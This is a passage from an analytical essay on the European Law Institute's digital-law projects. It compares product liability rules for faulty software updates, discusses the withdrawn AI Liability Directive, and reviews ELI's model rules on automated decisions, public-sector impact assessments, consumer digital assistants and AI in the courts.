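The matches are weak evidence of ELI's influence. ELI announced its draft on 11 August 2022, only seven weeks before the Commission published its proposal, which was probably too late to shape it much. ELI's response of January 2022 is more likely to have had an influence. However, ELI and the Commission could both draw on the 2019 expert report, and both modelled the rule on platforms on the same recent EU legislation. Many others also lobbied for changes while Parliament and the Council negotiated.

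According to ELI's project page, *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive*, two Commission officials gave "very positive" feedback at a webinar on the response. This is ELI's best evidence of its influence. An official document crediting ELI with a particular rule would be much stronger evidence, but the page mentions none.

### A heating controller under three sets of rules

Suppose a family buys a smart heating controller. Two years later, the manufacturer sends a faulty update. The controller overheats and starts a fire that damages the kitchen. The update also erases files on a connected computer that were not backed up, including family photos and the accounts of the owner's small business.

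Under the 1985 directive, the owner can claim for the damage to the kitchen if it exceeds €500, but must prove that the controller was defective and caused the fire. The manufacturer will reply that the controller was safe when it went into circulation. The owner can argue that the update is part of the product, but the directive does not settle this point, so the outcome is hard to predict. The directive probably does not cover the files, so the owner would have to try a fault-based claim for them under national law.

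ELI's draft would remove the manufacturer's main defence, because the defect came from an authorised update. The owner would still have to prove the defect, with whatever help national law offered. If safety law required the controller to keep logs and the manufacturer refused to hand them over, the manufacturer would have to disprove the defect. The draft covers both the photos and the business accounts, but the photos may have little financial value, and the draft leaves compensation for distress to national law.

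The owner also has a strong claim over the fire under the 2024 directive. The manufacturer sent the update, so it cannot avoid liability by arguing that the controller was safe when sold. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose its records of the update, and must presume a defect if it refuses. A fire in ordinary use may also count as an obvious malfunction, which leads to the same presumption. The owner can claim for the photos, subject to the same doubt about their value, but not for the business accounts.

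The two newer texts differ more if the update comes late. Suppose the manufacturer sends it nine years after the sale and the fire breaks out two years later. Under ELI's draft, the ten-year limit for property damage runs from the latest update, so the claim is in time. Under the 2024 directive, the ten years normally run from when the controller was placed on the market, and an update restarts the period only if it substantially modifies the product. ELI's rule is better for owners of long-lived devices, but it could make manufacturers reluctant to keep updating old ones.

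### The new directive and AI chatbots

The 2024 directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones. Courts will therefore apply both for years. A controller that went on sale in 2025 generally stays under the old rules, even if a faulty update arrives in 2027.

It is not yet clear how far the new directive covers chatbots and social media, because it applies to software but not to services, and a chatbot can look like either. In the United States, families have sued providers over addiction, depression and suicide, and ELI expects similar cases in Europe. Its 2026 paper on defective software, published after Pichonnaz's presidency, lists him as a "further author" in addition to three main authors.

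ELI suggests asking who primarily uses the software. If the provider offers it as a tool for customers, it is a product. If the provider uses it to deliver something else, the offering is a service, although the software behind it may still be a defective product. On this test, a companion chatbot for consumers is clearly a product. The test is sensible, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Even if the chatbot is a product, a victim would have to show that it caused a medically recognised injury, and anxiety below that level does not count.

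### The AI Liability Directive and the dispute over reviving it

On the same day as its product liability proposal, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. If a defendant refused, the court would presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care. In certain cases the court would also presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output, although the victim would still have to show that the output caused the harm.

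ELI accepted that people harmed by AI needed help proving their claims, but objected to what it called "an extremely complex set of provisions specifically for AI". Other technologies can be just as opaque, and ELI saw no reason to give the people they harm less protection. It preferred its own chapter on breaches of safety law, which would have applied to every technology.

In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. ELI's chapter had also been rejected, so fault-based claims remained mainly a matter for national law. In October 2026, a dispute arose over reviving the directive, but much of each side's case had already been made in 2022.

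The main argument for reviving the proposed AI Liability Directive is that the new Product Liability Directive leaves out important kinds of harm. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of a biased system has usually suffered no injury or property damage, and may be unable to find out what went wrong. The proposal's right to evidence would help with this. In the Commission's earlier consultation, consumer organisations and many citizens wanted to go further, with strict liability for AI that could seriously injure people.

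Businesses opposed strict liability, and Google told the Commission that it would have "a profound chilling effect on innovation". This objection is weaker against the withdrawn proposal, which kept the requirement of fault. A better objection is that the proposal would have brought little legal certainty. *Towards a New Regime of Civil Liability for AI Systems* observes that the proposal let states keep rules more favourable to victims and did not settle which kinds of damage they had to compensate. A rejected job applicant might therefore have obtained the evidence and still received nothing. Reviving the proposal unchanged would not solve this problem, while ELI's alternative would at least have given victims a claim for financial loss in every member state.

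## Automated decisions by authorities, courts and traders

Besides its texts on liability for harm caused by software, ELI published rules during Pichonnaz's presidency on how companies, public authorities and courts should use software to make decisions. He reviewed two of the main texts on automated decisions as an Assessor but drafted neither.

### Twelve principles for automated decisions

Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, then a member of ELI's Executive Committee, wrote the Innovation Paper *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022). It lists Pichonnaz only as ELI's President. The existing EU rules on automated decisions were spread across separate laws, each covering only some systems. The best-known rule, article 22 of the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell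 wanted principles that would apply to all automated decision-making systems, from those that recommend films to those that refuse loans.

Most duties fall on the "operator", the business or public body that benefits from using the system and controls its risks. Operators may automate a decision if the system complies with the law that would apply to a human decision. Nobody may then deny the result legal effect merely because software produced it. For example, software that seizes money from a debtor's bank account would have to wait until the debtor's time to object had run out.

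The decision counts as the operator's own, even if another company wrote the software. The operator also bears the risk of harm, but would usually have to pay compensation only if it was at fault.

Several principles protect the people affected:

- The operator must tell them that the decision is automated, unless this is obvious.
- It must be able to trace how the system reached a particular decision.
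- It cannot use the software's complexity as an excuse for giving no reasons.
- It must let people exercise their rights, such as the right to complain, through a human.
- It must supervise the system in proportion to the risk.
- It must offer human review of selected significant decisions.

Under the last two principles, operators should consider the effects on society and apply all the other principles according to risk. A school that uses software to assign classrooms need only check it occasionally. A ride-hailing platform that automatically dismisses drivers who complete fewer than five rides a week has to do much more. If a driver missed the target because the phone in the car failed, the platform should explain the dismissal and have a person review it on request.

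The principle on human review is weaker than it looks because, where no law requires review, the operator decides which decisions qualify and on what terms. A platform could therefore exclude the dismissals that drivers would most want to contest. ELI itself has made the clearest use of the paper so far, taking its definition of automated decision-making into a later project on consumer contracts.

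### Impact assessments by public authorities

ELI went further for public authorities and drafted a full procedure in its *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022). The Reporters were Marc Clément, a French administrative judge, and the law professors Paul Craig and Jens-Peter Schneider. Marek Wierzbowski, a Polish professor, chaired the team, and Pichonnaz was one of four Assessors. The Council approved the text on 22 January 2022, according to ELI's *Council Decision CD 2022/2* (2022).

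The rules apply to software that makes a public authority's decisions or helps its staff to make them, whether or not it uses AI. As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes, the drafters chose this wide scope because people often disagree about what counts as AI, and because conventional software can also be risky.

An authority first has to find out whether its system needs an assessment. The legislature would draw up one list of systems that always need an assessment and another of systems that never do. ELI left both lists empty because it considered the choice political, but it suggested putting facial recognition, decisions on social security and some predictive policing on the list of systems that always need one. The authority must screen any system on neither list with a questionnaire that produces a risk score. In ELI's sample questions, an irreversible decision adds at least three points,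 and consulting the affected communities about fairness takes one off. If the score shows a substantial risk, the authority must carry out an assessment. Whatever the score, it must publish its answers within two weeks.

The score falls by up to ten points if another authority has already assessed the same system. This saves work, but later authorities would be less likely to look for a fault that the first assessment missed.

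The authority then writes a report, which covers:

- how the system works, what data its developers used and how well it performs
- its effects on individual rights, democracy, society and the environment
- its effects on the authority itself, including the risk that staff will trust it too much or too little
- the safeguards, such as human control, data security and ways to obtain redress
- whether the system is necessary, proportionate and lawful, and whether there are reasonable alternatives

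For most systems, the authority can now publish the report and start using the system. If the system is high-risk, an independent expert board audits the report first. The experts can examine the source code and training data and test the system. The authority then publishes the report and the audit, leaving out any secrets, and consults the public for at least 30 days. It must let the people whom the system specifically affects take part. It answers the criticisms in a reasoned final opinion. It reviews the system after six months of use and every two years after that. In an emergency, such as an epidemic, it may use the system first and assess it immediately afterwards.

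An authority does not need approval to use a system and may go ahead even if the experts find serious faults. The supervisory authority can act to stop a system only if there was no proper assessment, and people can challenge decisions in court on the same ground. The procedure therefore relies heavily on publicity, which may work for a controversial system that newspapers write about, but less well for one that few people notice.

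### The AI Act's assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a narrower assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

| | ELI's Model Rules | AI Act, article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Software on the legislature's list or with at least a substantial risk score, with or without AI | AI for uses on the Act's high-risk list, except critical infrastructure |
| Who assesses | Public authorities and others performing public functions | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
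| Contents | Performance, legality, alternatives and effects on rights, society and the authority | Planned use, people affected, likely harm, human oversight and the response if harm occurs |
| Expert audit | Yes, for high-risk systems | Not required |
| Public consultation | Yes, for high-risk systems | Not required |
| Publication | Whole report, without secrets | Public bodies register a summary, which is not public in areas such as policing |
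| Later review | After six months, then every two years | When the user considers it out of date |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for the uses on the Act's list, including the article 27 duties, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules now start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

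The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act did not require such an assessment, and the European Parliament pressed for one after ELI published its rules. The head of a Parliament unit on impact assessment had advised ELI's team, as had officials of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, so ELI's ideas could have reached the negotiators. However, many organisations were calling for such assessments, and article 27 lacks the expert audit and public consultation, the most distinctive parts of ELI's model.

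The rules attracted some official interest. Schneider presented *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) at a Commission webinar in June 2022. The Polish Prime Minister's office then initiated a translation, according to ELI's *AI and Public Administration* (2022). This suggests that the government wanted its officials to be able to read the rules, but it does not mean that Poland adopted them.

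### Is EU consumer law ready?

Consumers can also automate decisions, for example by using a digital assistant that might compare washing machines, choose one and order it. EU consumer law is largely written for people who do this themselves. A web shop, for example, must show the price clearly just before the consumer clicks the button that commits them to pay. This does little for a consumer whose software reads the page and clicks.

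Christian Twigg-Flesner and others wrote *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making*, the interim report of ELI's project on algorithmic contracts. They examined whether each of the main consumer directives would still work if a consumer used a digital assistant. In his slides for a 2023 seminar at the University of Reading, Twigg-Flesner calls a law that passes this test "ADM ready".

The study found that the directives were not fully suited to automated decision-making. It recommended clarifications and additions, and proposed eight principles for adapting consumer law, including principles on attribution and disclosure, according to ELI's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* and *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*. Twigg-Flesner's slides also include a proposed right for consumers to use digital assistants. Without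 this right, a shop could block assistants that are good at finding cheaper offers elsewhere.

The ELI Council approved the study on 27 November 2023 (*Council Decision CD 2023/20*, 2023). Nils Behrndt, a deputy director-general in the Commission's justice department, is listed as a participant in ELI's *High Level Forum on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so the Commission knew about the study.

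### The model rules on digital assistants

ELI adopted the algorithmic contracts project in 2022. The final text, the Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts, has 25 articles. The Fellows adopted it on 15 April 2025 and ELI announced it on 19 May, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). Twigg-Flesner, Christoph Busch, Marie Jull Sørensen and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell were the Reporters at the end of the project. Pichonnaz was one of three Assessors and opened a webinar on the rules in June 2025. The Commission, UNCITRAL and the consumer organisation BEUC followed the work as observers.

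The rules distinguish the contract under which a consumer obtains an assistant from the contracts that the assistant helps the consumer make with traders. According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), ELI treats the assistant as a tool whose actions normally count as the consumer's own. Article 22 makes an exception where the assistant departs from what could reasonably be expected of it.

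Under article 6, the supplier must keep the consumer in control by asking for confirmation or allowing an objection, or else let the consumer opt out entirely. Articles 12 and 15 cover conflicts of interest, which could arise if the supplier earned commission from certain shops, and the supplier's duty to warn the consumer about problematic traders it becomes aware of. These duties protect the consumer, and the Innovation Paper's general duty to disclose automation would not help a shop, because that paper does not apply to purely personal activities.

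Suppose a consumer asks an assistant for two packs of printer paper and it orders 200. The consumer can stop the order if the assistant has to ask for confirmation, but may not notice in time if it only allows objections. In that case, the consumer can rely on article 22, because nobody would expect an assistant to multiply an order by a hundred, and should not have to pay for the paper.

By contrast, if the assistant ordered two packs of a slightly more expensive brand, and the consumer had not set a price limit or named a brand, the contract would probably bind the consumer, because people use an assistant to make this kind of choice. Existing EU law would still normally let the consumer withdraw within 14 days, though they might have to pay the return postage.

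A business that ordered the 200 packs would be in a weaker position. Under the Innovation Paper, the order would count as the business's own, and the business would have to prove that the mistake was excusable and that it had taken due care.

At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a professor at Wuhan University, doubted that treating assistants as tools really differed from treating them as agents. She also asked whether the rules were fair to traders when an assistant behaved unpredictably, and thought some liability rules might be too heavy for suppliers. Dirk Staudenmayer, a head of unit in the Commission's justice department, praised ELI's contribution to legal certainty but warned that some provisions might go too far and discourage innovation.

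Tang's point about traders is strong. The shop that receives an order for 200 packs may have no reason to suspect a mistake, and it did not help choose or design the assistant. The assistant's supplier is better placed to prevent the error, for example by questioning unusually large orders. The rules include a chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties, so the shop may be able to recover its costs from the supplier. If it cannot, article 22 moves the loss from one innocent party to another.

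Staudenmayer's comments were far from a promise to legislate. ELI may have more success with contracts. Its project with UNCITRAL, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, runs from December 2025 to March 2027 and should produce terms that companies can use without a new law.

### Digital fairness

The Commission was meanwhile checking whether consumer law protected people well enough online. It consulted the public from November 2022 to February 2023 and published its findings on 3 October 2024, according to the unofficial tracker *Fitness Check of EU Consumer Law on Digital Fairness*. The tracker lists addictive design, automated contracting and AI chatbots among the topics. Sørensen, Peter Rott and Karin Sein drafted ELI's reply, *European Commission's Public Consultation on Digital Fairness*, with two advisers, and Pichonnaz was not part of this group.

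The Commission's review led to its plan for a Digital Fairness Act, which was still being prepared in February 2026. That month the think tank CERRE published *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, which Busch co-wrote and member companies supported. It recommends that the Act fill gaps, simplify existing rules and work well with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its other topics include subscriptions, the protection of minors and personalisation. The recommendations are CERRE's, but Busch's involvement links the debate to ELI's work on assistants.

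Pichonnaz and Aneta Wiewiórowska-Domagalska, a member of ELI's Executive Committee in 2022, wrote a separate reply on the Commission's consumer policy for 2025 to 2030, *Increasing Competitiveness through a Revised Information Model*. It also deals with AI and other tools for putting consumer law into practice. The reply is better evidence of his own views on consumer law and technology than the model rules, which he only reviewed.

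### AI in the courts

Two ELI texts of 2024 contain short provisions on AI and justice. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge and ELI Vice-President, described them in a speech in Madrid on 1 June 2026, published as *ELI's Impact on the Courts, the Judiciary and Legal Practice* (2026). He did not mention Pichonnaz having any part in them.

Article 32 of ELI's Charter of Fundamental Constitutional Principles of a European Democracy covers automated decisions in general. Under the article, such decisions should not undermine individual rights or unduly limit access to the courts, and they must be transparent and accountable. The law should also specify which decisions a human must be able to review.

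Standard 23 of the ELI-Mount Scopus European Standards of Judicial Independence accepts that technology can make justice quicker and more consistent. But it requires judges to keep oversight of the proceedings, and their use of AI must respect their independence and the right to a fair trial.

The main ideas behind these provisions were in circulation before ELI's texts, although Vos, an officer of ELI, called the provisions "well ahead of the game". In December 2018, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter on AI in courts that called for transparency and user control. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act treated AI that helps judges to research and apply the law as high-risk. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that article 22 of the GDPR can cover a credit score if lenders rely heavily on it. ELI's texts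 usefully put these concerns into constitutional and judicial standards.

ELI's report on the digitalisation of civil justice, which Vos expected to appear in summer 2026, is more specific. Under its principle 15, courts should use AI where appropriate, with human oversight, and judges should use it only as an aid. AI should generally not replace a judge's decision, but the parties may agree to an automated decision if their consent is free, express and fully informed.

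Vos expected people to consent because they would otherwise wait years for a judge, but that pressure is the main problem with relying on consent. An injured person who urgently needs compensation may accept a computer's figure to avoid the delay, while the insurer can wait. The injured person's consent would be freer if they could still appeal to a human judge within a reasonable time.

He also noted that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, and that it is uncertain whether a machine can be one. If AI took over first-instance cases, he said, judges might lose the skills they need to decide appeals. He added that human oversight may become a formality, because a judge can approve hundreds of recommendations quickly but cannot check the reasoning behind each one.

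Vos suggested starting with uses of AI on which most people could agree, such as transcription, translation and perhaps small claims. He thought human judges should probably keep deciding supreme court, serious crime and child custody cases. He cited support from Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, for using AI to calculate personal injury damages, though this was not an endorsement of ELI's texts.

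### The Advocate General's opinion of 2022

In its activity report for 2022, ELI announced that an Advocate General at the Court of Justice had endorsed its work in an opinion. Advocates General advise the Court on cases, but the judges need not follow them. The announcement, which Pichonnaz signed with his two Vice-Presidents, does not identify the case or the ELI text. ELI had by then published 22 project texts in many areas of law, so the opinion may not have concerned technology. The announcement is therefore not evidence that the Court has used ELI's work on digital law.
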